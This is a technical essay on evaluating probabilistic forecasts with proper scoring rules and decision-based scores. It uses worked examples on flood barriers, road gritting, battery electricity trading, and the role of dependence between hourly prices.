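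*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) presents a general theory of truthful reporting for scores that, for any fixed report, are linear in the true distribution, apart from a constant. An average of daily losses has this property, but the Sharpe ratio doesn't because its denominator depends on how much the daily results vary. The one-line proof of propriety therefore doesn't carry over to the Sharpe ratio.

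### Judging forecasts only on extreme days

People tend to judge forecasts after a disaster. Suppose an auditor examines the council's gritting only on nights when frost came. Gritting was the cheaper choice on each of those nights, so a forecast of certain frost every night of the year would do best in this audit. The auditor leaves out the nights when grit would be wasted, which the council had to consider, so the auditor and the council are not counting the same loss.

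Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show how badly this can distort a ranking. In their simulation, the outcome is the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster knows in advance, with variance 1/3, and unpredictable noise with variance 2/3. The perfect forecast uses the known part. The unconditional forecast ignores it and gives the same standard normal distribution every time. The extremist forecast uses the known part but adds 2.5 to every prediction. The table gives average scores over 10,000 outcomes; lower scores are better.

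| Forecast | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, outcomes above 1.64 only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecast overall, but the best on the top 5% of outcomes. Selecting or weighting outcomes with a function $w(y)$ turns a proper score $S_0(P,y)$ into $w(y)\,S_0(P,y)$. If the true density is $g(y)$, the best report under the new score has a density proportional to $w(y)g(y)$. If only outcomes above 1.64 are selected, a forecaster does best by reporting that the outcome is certain to exceed 1.64.

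An honest forecaster will look bad in such a comparison. *Beyond the record* (2026) explains that an ideal forecast of the mean averages over high and low outcomes, so if the evaluator throws away the low ones, the forecast is too low on average for those that remain. This effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecast beats the extremist even on extreme outcomes once the noise is small enough.

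The problem affects current comparisons of weather models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with the European Centre's physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. All four predict single values instead of probabilities. When the comparison included only records that actually occurred, the physics-based model generally had the smallest squared error. But it predicted about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred. Of the records it predicted, 65% were false alarms, and it missed 47% of those that occurred. Aurora, one of the AI models, predicted 0.38 times as many heat records as occurred. Only 29% of its predictions were false alarms, but it missed 73% of the records that occurred. Under a weighted squared error that also counts false alarms, all three AI models did better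 than the physics-based model at longer lead times.

That does not settle which model a particular user should choose. Biegert and colleagues note that their weighted error penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, whereas a hospital preparing for heatwaves might want the opposite. A decision score can use the hospital's own costs. If extreme events are expensive, those costs already give them great weight, so the evaluator does not need to exclude other days to emphasise them.

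The threshold-weighted CRPS in the last column of the table is a remedy for evaluators who have no particular user in mind. It remains proper because it keeps all the outcomes and restricts only the thresholds, adding up the Brier penalties for those above 1.64. Lerch and colleagues also see no problem with grouping occasions by forecast instead of outcome, for example to check whether frost came on about 30% of the nights with a 30% forecast. This check would expose the hypothetical flood model in *Can we create a ‘race to the top’ for weather forecasts* (2026), which had predicted "10 of the last 3 large-scale floods" but was evaluated without its false-alarm rate.

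### When the decision changes the outcome

Putting up a barrier doesn't change whether the river floods, so the evaluator can calculate afterwards what either choice would have cost the warehouse owner. This is impossible when the action affects the outcome, and sometimes there is no correct forecast to reward. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives an example in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large Covid outbreak exceeds one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always comes. Any forecast above one half therefore leads to no outbreak, and any other forecast leads to one, so every forecast is wrong. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving one probability for an outbreak with distancing and another for an outbreak without it.

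But scoring these conditional forecasts creates a new incentive to lie. The same work adapts an example by Othman and Sandholm, illustrated here with a choice between two repairs. Repair A fixes a broken machine with probability 0.5 and repair B with probability 0.25. The owner chooses whichever has the higher forecast probability, and the evaluator computes the Brier score for the chosen repair. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.25. A forecaster who claims that A works with probability only 0.2 steers the owner to B and expects a better (lower) score of about 0.19, and the lie goes undetected because the owner never tries A.

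The decision score does better here than the Brier score. If the forecaster's reward is the owner's payoff, lying about A cuts the chance of a working machine from 0.5 to 0.25, which lowers the forecaster's expected reward too. The score remains proper because the forecast affects the machine only through the owner's choice of repair. But any report that ranks A first earns the same, so the score does not make the forecaster accurate about either repair. *Conditional Forecasts* gives a remedy when the evaluator knows the smallest gap in expected payoff between any two actions. Adding a strictly proper score, scaled to less than that gap, also makes the forecaster report the chosen action's probability correctly. The added reward is too small for the forecaster to gain by steering the owner to a worse action.

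Checking the forecast for a rejected action requires some experimentation. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), which summarises results by Chen and Kash, strict propriety requires the decision maker to choose at random, with some chance of taking each action. The evaluator then divides each score by the probability of the action taken. If the owner chose the less promising repair 10% of the time, that repair's score would be multiplied by ten whenever it was chosen. The forecaster's expected score would then be the sum of the Brier scores for both repairs. Lying about A would raise that total from about 0.44 to 0.53, so honesty would again earn the better score. The drawback is that the owner must sometimes knowingly choose the worse repair.

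Past records often have gaps for the same reason. A bank finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan. If a new forecast would have approved people whom the bank turned down, the bank cannot tell from its records what those loans would have earned. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this problem in bail decisions, where courts see reoffending only among defendants they release before trial. In medicine, treatment decisions can determine which patients' recovery doctors are able to observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore uses experts' judgements of what would have happened to the other patients, which it acknowledges are imperfect guesses.

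Battery studies usually assume that the battery's own trades do not move the market price. *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (2023) considers this reasonable for trades of one megawatt, but not for much larger volumes. A large battery would push prices up when buying and down when selling, so a calculation based on past prices would overstate its profit.

### Distorting a forecast on purpose

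An evaluator can test for these failures before comparing any real forecasts. The evaluator draws several thousand outcomes from one forecast distribution, so that the forecast is correct by construction, and runs the complete evaluation on them, including the trading rule, any selection of days and the final performance measure. The evaluator then distorts the forecast and repeats the evaluation on the same outcomes. Useful distortions include doubling or halving the spread, shifting the mean and exaggerating the probability of extremes. If a distortion raises the measured value by more than chance can explain, the evaluation rewards dishonest forecasts. Where actions affect outcomes, the simulation has to draw a separate outcome for each action, and the evaluation must use only the outcome of the action taken.

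The check should use simulated outcomes because real forecasts are imperfect. If a forecaster's distributions are too narrow, widening them may increase profit even under a proper score, because it corrects an error.

Testing in one simulated market is not enough, because a proper score must reward honest forecasts whatever the true distribution is. In the earlier table, the quantile rule at level 0.2 would pass with mean prices of €90 and €100, where both distortions reduce profit, but fail with means of €50 and €100. Repeating the test with different gaps between the mean prices, volatilities and correlations makes such a failure easier to find, but passing any number of tests does not prove that a score is proper.

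Some distortions will leave the value exactly unchanged. Propriety allows this, but the evaluation cannot detect those errors.

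## Finding forecasts that a decision cannot tell apart

The errors that a decision score misses depend on the available actions and their losses, so an evaluator can often identify those errors before seeing any outcomes.

### Three kinds of tie

Suppose a battery owner can buy one megawatt-hour at 03:00 or at 13:00 and sell it at 19:00. The battery has no storage losses, and the owner wants the highest expected profit. Three forecasts give these average prices:

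| Forecast | 03:00 | 13:00 | 19:00 | Best trade | Predicted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €20 | €40 | €60 | Buy at 03:00 | €40 |
| 2 | €40 | €20 | €60 | Buy at 13:00 | €40 |
| 3 | €10 | €40 | €90 | Buy at 03:00 | €80 |

Forecasts 1 and 2 have the same predicted value but lead to different trades. If prices turn out as in forecast 1, an owner who follows it earns €40, while one who follows forecast 2 earns €20. An evaluator can conclude nothing about quality from equal predicted values, because they are calculated without the actual outcomes.

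Forecasts 1 and 3 differ on two of the three prices, and one predicts twice as much profit as the other. But the owner buys at 03:00 with either forecast, so on any given day he or she earns the same amount with both, whatever the prices turn out to be. Even a longer test based on this decision could not distinguish them.

Different trades can also earn the same profit on average. Suppose the true average price is €30 at both 03:00 and 13:00. Forecasts 1 and 2 then have the same decision value in the long run, although their profits differ on most days and one will usually be ahead by chance in a short test. A change in the market can break this tie. For example, forecast 2 becomes more valuable if new solar farms lower the price at 13:00. Forecast 1 may also do better in winter and forecast 2 in summer, which an evaluator can find by splitting the results by season. Forecasts 1 and 3, by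 contrast, would earn the same profit every day, even if the market changed.

### When a decision score is strictly proper

A decision score is strictly proper exactly when, for any two different distributions $P$ and $Q$, the action chosen for $P$ is not a best action under $Q$. To prove this, assume that expected losses are finite and write out the regret from reporting $P$ when $Q$ is true:

$$S(P,Q)-S(Q,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}[\ell(a_P,Y)]-\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}[\ell(a,Y)].$$

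The right-hand side is zero if $a_P$ reaches the minimum, meaning it is a best action under $Q$, and positive otherwise. Strict propriety requires positive regret for every $P\neq Q$, which is the stated condition.

Two forecasts can lead to different actions and still have the same decision value. The flood barrier costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, so if the true probability of a flood is 0.1, putting it up and leaving it in storage both cost 10 on average. Under the tie rule, a decision-maker with the correct forecast of 0.1 puts the barrier up, while one with a forecast of 0.05 leaves it in storage. The false forecast therefore has no regret.

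A different tie rule would not help. Suppose $P$ and $Q$ share a best action, and let $M$ be an equal mixture of them. The expected loss of any action under $M$ is the average of its expected losses under $P$ and $Q$. Because $P$ and $Q$ share a best action, an action is best under $M$ only if it is best under both. The action the rule picks for $M$ is therefore also best under $P$, and the condition fails.

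Strict propriety therefore requires that no two distributions share any best action. Zhao, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences That Affect Decision Making*, state the condition in this form and also give a way to check a single pair. They compare the predicted loss under the mixture with the average of the two separate predicted losses:

$$D(P,Q)=S(M,M)-\tfrac12\big[S(P,P)+S(Q,Q)\big].$$

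This quantity is zero if $P$ and $Q$ share a best action and positive if they do not. For flood probabilities of 0.02 and 0.06, the predicted losses are 2 and 6, which average 4. The mixture has a flood probability of 0.04 and also a predicted loss of 4, so the difference is zero. For probabilities of 0.02 and 0.40, the average predicted loss is 6, but the mixture's is 10. The difference of 4 is the extra predicted loss from having to use one action for both cases. Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea to climate change by measuring the extra loss from keeping one set of energy infrastructure for a whole period instead of adapting it.

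The plot of predicted loss against forecast probability, which has one straight piece for each action, shows the same thing. In *Informational Substitutes*, which uses payoffs instead of losses, a score is strictly proper when the plot of the best expected payoff is strictly convex, meaning it curves upward with no straight pieces. With losses, the plot must be strictly concave instead. The Brier score meets this condition, but the flood barrier decision does not because its plot is made of straight pieces.

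### How actions divide forecasts into groups

Grünwald and Dawid prove that the expected loss of any fixed action is linear in the distribution. If $M$ gives weight $\lambda$ to $P$ and $1-\lambda$ to $Q$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{M}[\ell(a,Y)]=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(a,Y)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(a,Y)].$$

Suppose action $a$ is best under both $P$ and $Q$. No other action has a lower expected loss under either forecast, so none has a lower expected loss under their mixture $M$. The forecasts for which $a$ is a best action therefore form a *convex* set, meaning that every mixture of two members is also a member.

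A list of $K$ actions divides all possible forecasts into at most $K$ such sets, which overlap only where actions tie. The flood barrier decision has two, one on each side of a probability of 0.1. There are infinitely many forecast distributions, so some must share an action, and no decision with a finite list of actions can give a strictly proper score.

Convexity implies that if several models all lead to the same action, a weighted average of their probabilities also leads to it, apart from ties. The combined forecast can therefore have more decision value than the individual forecasts only when they lead to different actions.

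The argument doesn't carry over to CVaR, because CVaR is not linear in the distribution. The cautious owner trades only if the CVaR for the worst quarter of cases is above zero. Suppose one model predicts a profit of €1 for certain. Another predicts a loss of €10 with probability 0.2 and a profit of €50 otherwise, which gives a CVaR of €2. The owner would trade on either forecast. But an equal mixture of the two has a CVaR of −€3.40, so the owner would not trade on it. There are still no more groups than actions, but a mixture can belong to a different group from both of its parts.

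### Twenty-four prices and one trade

The owner of a battery that can charge fully in one hour either buys one full load during the day and sells it in a later hour, or does nothing. A day has $24\times 23/2=276$ pairs of hours with the purchase first, so there are 277 possible actions, including not trading. Grouping all joint distributions of the 24 prices by the action the owner would choose therefore gives at most 277 groups.

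An owner who maximises expected profit needs only the 24 average hourly prices to choose among these actions, because profit is the selling price minus the buying price, adjusted for storage losses. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, explains that averages are enough whenever the payoff is linear in the uncertain quantities. Errors in the spread, the extremes or the dependence between hours therefore don't affect the owner's choice. Liu also explains that the groups of forecasts leading to the same trade are cones in the space of average prices, because multiplying every forecast price by the same positive number leaves the best trade unchanged. For example, an owner whose forecast was twice the true price in every hour would earn as much as one with a correct forecast.

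Hirsch and Ziel's Proposition 2 states the general result for batteries: a different forecast can give the same value of the owner's objective as a perfect forecast and rank all pairs of hours in the same order. They correctly conclude that battery trading cannot give a strictly proper score, but equal predicted values are neither necessary nor sufficient for equal payoffs. Forecasts 1 and 2 above have equal predicted values and different payoffs, while forecasts 1 and 3 have different predicted values and equal payoffs. Two forecasts give the same payoff whenever they rank the same pair of hours first.

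In their example, the owner maximises expected revenue, and the wrong forecast has the right average prices in the cheapest and the most expensive hours. In every other hour, it can have any average between those two. The scrambled forecast below is built this way for six hours of a day. The flat forecast ranks the hours correctly by price but makes the price differences between them far too small.

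| Average price per MWh | 02:00 | 04:00 | 10:00 | 14:00 | 19:00 | 21:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | €30 | €20 | €60 | €50 | €100 | €90 |
| Scrambled forecast | €80 | €20 | €30 | €70 | €100 | €40 |
| Flat forecast | €41 | €40 | €43 | €42 | €45 | €44 |

In all three rows, the best trade is to buy at 04:00 and sell at 19:00. With one megawatt-hour and no storage losses, the owner can expect to earn €80 by following any of them.

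Suppose the owner switches to a battery that holds the same amount of energy but needs two hours to charge and two to discharge. The owner now has to buy half a load in each of two hours and sell half a load in each of two others. With the true averages, the best plan is to buy at 02:00 and 04:00 and sell at 19:00 and 21:00. The scrambled forecast leads the owner to buy at 04:00 and 10:00 and sell at 14:00 and 19:00.

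| Forecast | Mean absolute error in the averages | Expected profit, one-hour battery | Expected profit, two-hour battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| True averages | €0 | €80 | €70 |
| Scrambled | €25.00 | €80 | €35 |
| Flat | €26.17 | €80 | €70 |

With the new battery, trading on the scrambled forecast earns half as much as trading on the true averages, so the two can now be told apart. The flat forecast still cannot be told apart from the true averages, although its average error is slightly larger than that of the scrambled one. Hirsch and Ziel make the same comparison for a full day. Their wrong forecasts lead to the ideal trade for a one-hour battery but to plans far from the best for two-hour and four-hour batteries.

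Some forecast errors that lose money with a one-hour battery lose none with a two-hour battery, even though the two-hour battery has far more possible plans. A forecast that swapped the prices at 02:00 and 04:00 would cost the owner of a one-hour battery €10, but the owner of a two-hour battery would buy in both hours anyway and lose nothing.

Hirsch and Ziel add that ranking all hours correctly is enough to choose the best trade. This is true only if the cheapest hour comes before the most expensive one. For example, if four hours have average prices of €40, €70, €10 and €30, the best trade is to buy in the first hour and sell in the second, for a profit of €30. If the second price were €50, the ranking would be the same, but the best trade would be to buy in the third hour and sell in the fourth.

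Hirsch and Ziel point out that evaluating a forecast by battery trading differs from using a weighted scoring rule such as the threshold-weighted CRPS, in which the evaluator fixes in advance which outcomes count. Only a few hours count in battery trading, and they depend partly on the forecast itself, because they are the hours in which it leads the owner to trade.

### How much of the forecast a decision uses

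Some decisions depend on much more of the forecast than others.

| Decision | What determines the action | Two forecasts it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Grit the roads or not, with a threshold of 0.2 | Whether one probability exceeds the threshold | A 60% and a 90% chance of frost |
| Order newspapers, with a quantile level of 0.75 | One quantile | 40 customers for certain; no customers or 40, with equal probability |
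| Choose a number and lose its squared distance from the outcome | The mean | 50 for certain; 0 or 100, with equal probability |
| Bet all one's wealth across every outcome to maximise expected log wealth | Every probability | None |

The vendor and the person choosing a number both have an unlimited range of possible actions, yet each uses only one number from the forecast. Strict propriety requires many possible actions, but having them does not guarantee it. Some forecast errors change the mean but not a quantile. If the highest demand in the forecast rose from 50 customers to 500, the vendor would still order 40 newspapers, but the mean would increase sharply.

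The bettor's problem is the one that Grünwald and Dawid call Kelly gambling. Suppose the bettor stakes a fraction $b(y)$ of their wealth on each outcome $y$, with the fractions adding up to 1, and a winning bet returns $o(y)$ euros per euro staked. When $y$ occurs, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by $b(y)\,o(y)$, so its logarithm changes by

$$\log b(y)+\log o(y).$$

Only the first term depends on the bets. Its expected value under the forecast is highest when $b(y)=p(y)$ for every outcome, which is also why the logarithmic score is strictly proper. The bettor's decision score is therefore the logarithmic score minus $\log o(y)$, which does not depend on the forecast.

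This decision easily separates the two frost forecasts in the first row of the table. Suppose the true probability of frost is 0.6 and a winning bet on either outcome doubles the stake. A bettor who follows the forecast of 0.6 gains about 2% per bet on average in the long run. One who follows the forecast of 0.9 loses about 25% per bet, because on the 40% of nights without frost, only the 10% of their wealth that they bet against frost wins.

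Few users face a decision like this. For electricity prices, the user would have to bet separately on every combination of 24 hourly prices. Even a small restriction can bring back ties between forecasts. For example, if the bettor may hold back some money and the odds are poor, many different forecasts lead to no bet.

A decision also depends on more of the forecast when some choices can wait for new information. Suppose a battery owner can buy at €105 tonight and sell tomorrow at either 18:00 or 20:00, and will see the 18:00 price before choosing. The 20:00 price averages €100 whatever the 18:00 price is. If the 18:00 price is certain to be €100, the owner should not buy. If it is equally likely to be €80 or €120, the owner should buy, because selling at 18:00 when the price is €120 and waiting until 20:00 when it is €80 brings in €110 on average. The two forecasts have the same average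 prices but lead to different actions. Liu explains that, in general, the best later choice depends on what happens in the meantime, so averages alone no longer determine the value of the earlier choice.

Liu also cites a result by Er and Liu for vendors with several products. For some of these vendors, no single demand figure for each product leads to the best orders, so the one-quantile rule for newspapers does not always extend to them.

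### When the order of prices is almost right

Forecasts can lead to different actions and still be almost impossible to separate by decision value. In *When Forecast Accuracy Fails*, Falezza (2026) looked for the point at which better price forecasts stop adding value to a battery. The simulated battery could hold 10 megawatt-hours and fully charge or discharge in one hour. It traded in the German intraday market, where participants can buy and sell power until shortly before delivery, and an algorithm recalculated its plan every 15 minutes.

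Falezza measured how well each forecast ordered the prices with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of time slots in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. Falezza measured value as the algorithm's revenue with the forecast, divided by the revenue it would earn if it knew all prices in advance.

Across 24,000 simulations with artificial forecasts, this share rose steeply until $\tau$ reached about 0.7, gaining around 22 percentage points for each 0.15 increase in $\tau$. It levelled off when $\tau$ was between 0.85 and 0.95, and forecasts above that range captured at least 97% of the possible revenue. The range was the same in the crisis years 2022 and 2023 as in calmer years. Even the bottom of the range is demanding, since a $\tau$ of 0.85 means that 92.5% of all pairs are in the right order.

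Falezza also compared several practical forecasts over 2023–2025:

| Forecast | Mean absolute error per MWh | Kendall's $\tau$ | Share of possible revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of machine learning and day-ahead prices | €1.30 | 0.948 | 99.7% |
| Day-ahead prices | €2.22 | 0.928 | 99.5% |
| Machine learning | €2.75 | 0.918 | 99.2% |
| Yesterday's prices | €30.10 | 0.000 | 32.8% |

The hybrid's error is less than half that of the machine-learning forecast, but the improvement raises a battery's revenue by less than €9 a day, out of about €1,750. An evaluator who looked only at revenue would need a lot of data to tell the top three forecasts apart.

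Falezza concludes that how well a forecast orders prices, not its absolute error, is the main predictor of its value. The practical forecasts cannot test this because both measures rank them identically. The simulations are better evidence, but the threshold at which value levels off depends on how Falezza made the artificial forecasts. The main method mixed real prices with random noise, which also shrank the differences between high and low prices. With two other methods that kept those differences at their real size, value levelled off only at a $\tau$ of about 0.95 to 0.99. Smaller price differences lead to more cautious trading, so mistakes in the order do less damage.

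Falezza's explanation is that the best plan depends mainly on the order of prices, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves the plan unchanged. This overlooks storage losses, although the simulated battery loses nearly 10% of its energy between buying and selling. The flat forecast from the earlier table puts every hour in the right order, but if a two-hour battery loses a tenth of its energy, buying half a load at €41 to sell at €44 no longer seems worthwhile. The owner then leaves half the battery unused and earns €35 instead of €60.50.

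The simulations also assume that the battery trades at average 15-minute prices and never affects the market. The threshold is based only on German price data, so Falezza expects it to differ elsewhere. Because the forecasts are single price paths, the simulations do not measure how much value a forecast distribution would add for an owner who cares about risk.

### When it is right to ignore an error

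All this is arguably a strength, since a user wants better decisions and the measure ignores errors that don't affect them. Liu gives an example in which the more accurate forecast leads to worse decisions. A driver chooses between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and another whose cost depends on a feature $x$, such as the weather. The driver should change roads at about $x=1$. A straight line fitted to all the data by least squares predicts costs well overall but puts the change at $x=4$. Another line fits the data much worse but puts the change in the right place, so a driver who follows it chooses better.

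Hirsch and Ziel accept this reply for a stable application. They write that if only one decision matters, one can even argue that statistical scores are obsolete and that forecasters should train their models directly on the decision. The scrambled forecast is then as good as the truth for someone who will always own a one-hour battery.

The reply also depends on future occasions resembling those in the test. Suppose a forecaster always gives one and a half times the true probability of frost. If the true probability is 0.05 on some nights and 0.5 on the others, the forecasts are 0.075 and 0.75, and the council, with its threshold of 0.2, makes the right choice every time. Suppose the next winter has many nights with a true probability of 0.15. The forecast on those nights is 0.225, so the council, still using the threshold of 0.2, spends €10,000 on gritting to avoid an expected loss of €7,500.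 The forecaster's error, which cost nothing in the test, then costs the council €2,500 on average on each of those nights.

The reply fails if the decision may change. Companies buy new batteries, grit prices rise, and other departments start using the same forecast. Hirsch and Ziel consider this the main practical risk, and recommend a general-purpose forecast, judged by a strictly proper score, for anyone whose assets may change. The owner who chose the scrambled forecast because it matched the true one on a one-hour battery would lose half the expected profit after switching to a two-hour battery.

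Even when the decision is fixed, a forecaster who is steadily improving may see no progress in decision value for a long time. Liu shows that in problems like the one-hour battery, a small change in the forecast almost never changes this value, which jumps when the forecast crosses into another group. Liu adds that training on decisions helps most when the model is too simple to describe the data. When the model can represent the truth, it can learn faster from ordinary training on prediction errors, because that training uses information that does not affect the decision.

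Before comparing two forecasts, an evaluator can count how often they lead to different actions. If two battery forecasts choose the same trade on 340 days out of 365, all the difference in their value comes from the other 25 days. The evaluator can also check how close each forecast is to a change of action. With the true averages in the price table, a single price would have to move by more than €10 to change the one-hour trade. With the flat forecast, a move of just over €1 is enough, so a small change could make it choose a different trade from the true averages.

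Hirsch and Ziel also suggest ranking forecasts by a weighted combination of decision value and a statistical score. Adding any positive multiple of a strictly proper score to a decision score makes the total strictly proper, because a false forecast never improves the expected decision score and always worsens the expected statistical score. The evaluator still has to choose the weight, which sets how many euros a point of the statistical score is worth, and the user's decision does not determine it.

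## Checking whether dependence between outcomes matters

Forecasting 24 hourly prices jointly takes much more work than forecasting each hour separately, and many decisions are the same either way. An evaluator can usually tell from the form of the payoff whether dependence between outcomes affects a decision.

### Which part of the forecast a decision uses

When the payoff is linear in the outcomes and the user cares only about its average, the means are enough, as they were for the battery owner. *Bidding and Scheduling in Energy Markets* (Beykirch, Janke and Steinke, 2022) applies this rule to a power plant whose operator commits today to tomorrow's output. The rule holds even if the plant is expensive to start and its output is limited, as long as prices are the only uncertainty, because each price multiplies a quantity the operator has already fixed.

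Losses that add up over several sites depend only on the marginals. Suppose a company has two warehouses on different rivers and can afford one flood barrier. The first warehouse floods with probability 0.3 and would lose 100, and the second floods with probability 0.2 and would lose 200. The barrier prevents an expected loss of 30 at the first and 40 at the second, so it belongs at the second, whether the rivers always flood together or never do. In general,

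$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \ell_i(a_i,Y_i)\Big]=\sum_i \mathbb{E}\,[\ell_i(a_i,Y_i)],$$

and each term on the right uses the marginal distribution of one site. The shared budget limits which actions the company can combine, but it does not change any of these expectations. An insurance policy that paid out only when the total loss passed some limit would break the rule, because the total depends on whether the floods coincide.

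A risk-averse user with a linear payoff needs only the distribution of the combination they trade. For an owner who buys at night and sells in the evening, this is the distribution of the margin between the two prices. Dependence between the prices matters only through its effect on that distribution.

Other payoffs depend directly on whether outcomes coincide. In each row of the table, the last two columns have the same marginals but different best actions.

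| Decision | Each outcome alone | If independent | If they always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital can hire a generator for €2,000. It loses €50,000 if both its power lines fail | Each line fails with probability 0.1 | Expected loss €500: don't hire | Expected loss €5,000: hire |
| A factory pays €100 per megawatt of its peak demand. For €120 it can rent equipment that keeps the peak at 1 MW | Demand in each of two hours is 1 or 3 MW, equally likely | Expected saving €150: rent | Expected saving €100: don't rent |
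| A site has 1 MWh in its battery. It can buy another for the second hour at €100, or risk paying €300 if it runs short | In each of two hours, the site needs 1 MWh with probability 1/2 | Expected penalty €75: don't buy | Expected penalty €150: buy |

The last row shows the effect of a storage limit. The battery can cover a shortage in either hour but not in both, so planning for the site requires knowing how often the two shortages occur together.

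A trading rule may also use dependence that the user's goal does not require. In *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning*, Chen, Lerch and colleagues (2025) consider a producer who has to sell one megawatt-hour in one of ten short trading periods. In one of their strategies, the producer sells in the period that has the highest price in the most simulated price paths. This choice depends on how prices move together, but a producer who commits to one period and wants the highest average revenue needs only the ten mean prices. The strategy can therefore choose the wrong period. Suppose one period pays €50 for certain and another pays €51 with probability 0.6 and €20 otherwise. The strategy would choose the second, which pays only €38.60 on average.

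### What energy companies need to forecast

Beykirch and colleagues work out the simplest sufficient forecast for a range of energy decisions. In a *fixed schedule*, the company commits to a quantity for each hour. With a *bidding curve*, it tells the market how much it would buy or sell at each possible price. Demand here means the company's demand minus its wind and solar output.

| Equipment | Fixed schedule, demand known | Bidding curve, demand known | Fixed schedule, demand uncertain | Bidding curve, demand uncertain |
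|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant without start-up costs | Mean prices | No forecast | Mean prices; marginal distribution of demand | Price and demand jointly, hour by hour |
| Plant with start-up costs | Mean prices | Prices of neighbouring hours jointly | Mean prices; demand in neighbouring hours jointly | Price and demand in neighbouring hours jointly |
| Storage | Mean prices | All prices jointly | Mean prices; demand in all hours jointly | All prices and demand jointly |

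The entry is "no forecast" because a plant with a fuel cost of €50 per megawatt-hour and no start-up cost should offer its power at €50, so that it runs whenever that is profitable.

The entries for start-up costs apply when each hour's price and demand alone determine whether the plant runs. The joint distribution of neighbouring hours is then enough. An operator who can keep the plant idling through a quiet hour to avoid a restart also needs to know how hours further apart depend on each other. Suppose a company needs the plant in the first and third of three hours with probability 1/2 each, and never in the second. A start costs €100. If the operator always shuts down in the second hour, expected start-up costs are €100 whether the two needs are independent or always coincide. If idling costs €40, the operator will idle whenever the plant is needed in both hours, and the expected cost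 of starting and idling is €85 if the needs are independent and €70 if they coincide. A company that could pay €80 to avoid these costs would do so only if the needs were independent. The joint distributions for neighbouring hours are the same in both cases, because the plant is never needed in the second hour.

Even when dependence between outcomes matters to a decision in theory, forecasting it may hardly improve the result. Beykirch and colleagues simulated a plant that could run in two hours with normally distributed prices. They compared bidding curves based on the mean prices, on the marginals with the hours treated as independent, and on the true joint distribution. Without start-up costs, all three did equally well. As start-up costs made up more of the total cost, using the marginals instead of the means increased profit by more, though the gain was smaller when the prices were highly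 correlated. The joint distribution improved significantly on the marginals only when the correlation was very strong.

### Three forecasts with the same price spread

Let $P_b$ be the price at which a battery owner buys and $P_s$ the price at which the owner sells, with standard deviations $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_s$ and correlation $\rho$. Without storage losses, the profit on one megawatt-hour is $P_s-P_b$. Its variance is the average of the squared difference between the two prices' deviations from their means. Multiplying out the square gives

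$$\operatorname{Var}(P_s-P_b)=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_s^2-2\rho\,\sigma_b\sigma_s.$$

A forecaster can therefore exaggerate the uncertainty of each price and make up for it by exaggerating the correlation. The three forecasts below are normal distributions with mean prices of €50 and €90. Suppose forecast 1 is true.

| | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Forecast 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of each price | €20 | €40 | €14.14 |
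| Correlation | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the spread | €20 | €20 | €20 |
| Standard deviation of the sum | €34.6 | €77.5 | €20 |
| Extra expected logarithmic score per day | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

In all three forecasts, the spread is normal with a mean of €40 and a variance of 400, so every risk measure computed from the profit distribution is the same. For example, CVaR for the worst quarter of cases is €14.6. The owner therefore makes the same choice and earns the same amount each day whichever forecast is used, however risk-averse he or she is.

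The logarithmic score separates the forecasts because it also takes account of the sum of the prices. When two normally distributed prices have equal variances, their sum and difference are independent, so the score splits into one part for each. The part for the difference is the same for all three forecasts. If $v$ is the true variance of the sum and $v_F$ the forecast variance, the expected excess is

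$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{v}{v_F}-1+\ln\frac{v_F}{v}\right).$$

The true variance is 1,200. The two false forecasts put it at 6,000 and 400, which gives an excess of about 0.40 and 0.45 *nats* respectively (the unit of the score with natural logarithms). Over ten days, forecast 1 has an expected lead of 4 nats over forecast 2, which means it has typically given the observed prices more than 50 times the density.

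The differences between the forecasts would matter to a different user, such as a factory that buys one megawatt-hour in each of the two hours and so pays the sum of the prices. Its average bill on the most expensive quarter of days would be €184 under forecast 1, €238 under forecast 2 and €165 under forecast 3, so a cautious factory would accept quite different fixed-price contracts depending on which forecast it used.

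Hirsch and Ziel construct the same kind of tie with storage losses, but their formulas add the correlation term in some places and subtract it in others. The term should be subtracted, because the owner buys at one price and sells at the other. If the battery loses 5% in charging and 5% in discharging, the standard deviations of the profit in this example become €20.1, €20.4 and €20.1. The tie is no longer exact, but an evaluator would be unlikely to detect the difference from profits.

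### What a loss-free battery never sees

If the same random amount, with a variance of 200 and independent of everything else, is added to both prices in forecast 3, the result is forecast 1. Adding another with a variance of 1,200 produces forecast 2. Trading decisions for a loss-free battery cannot reveal such a shift, even if the battery trades in all 24 hours.

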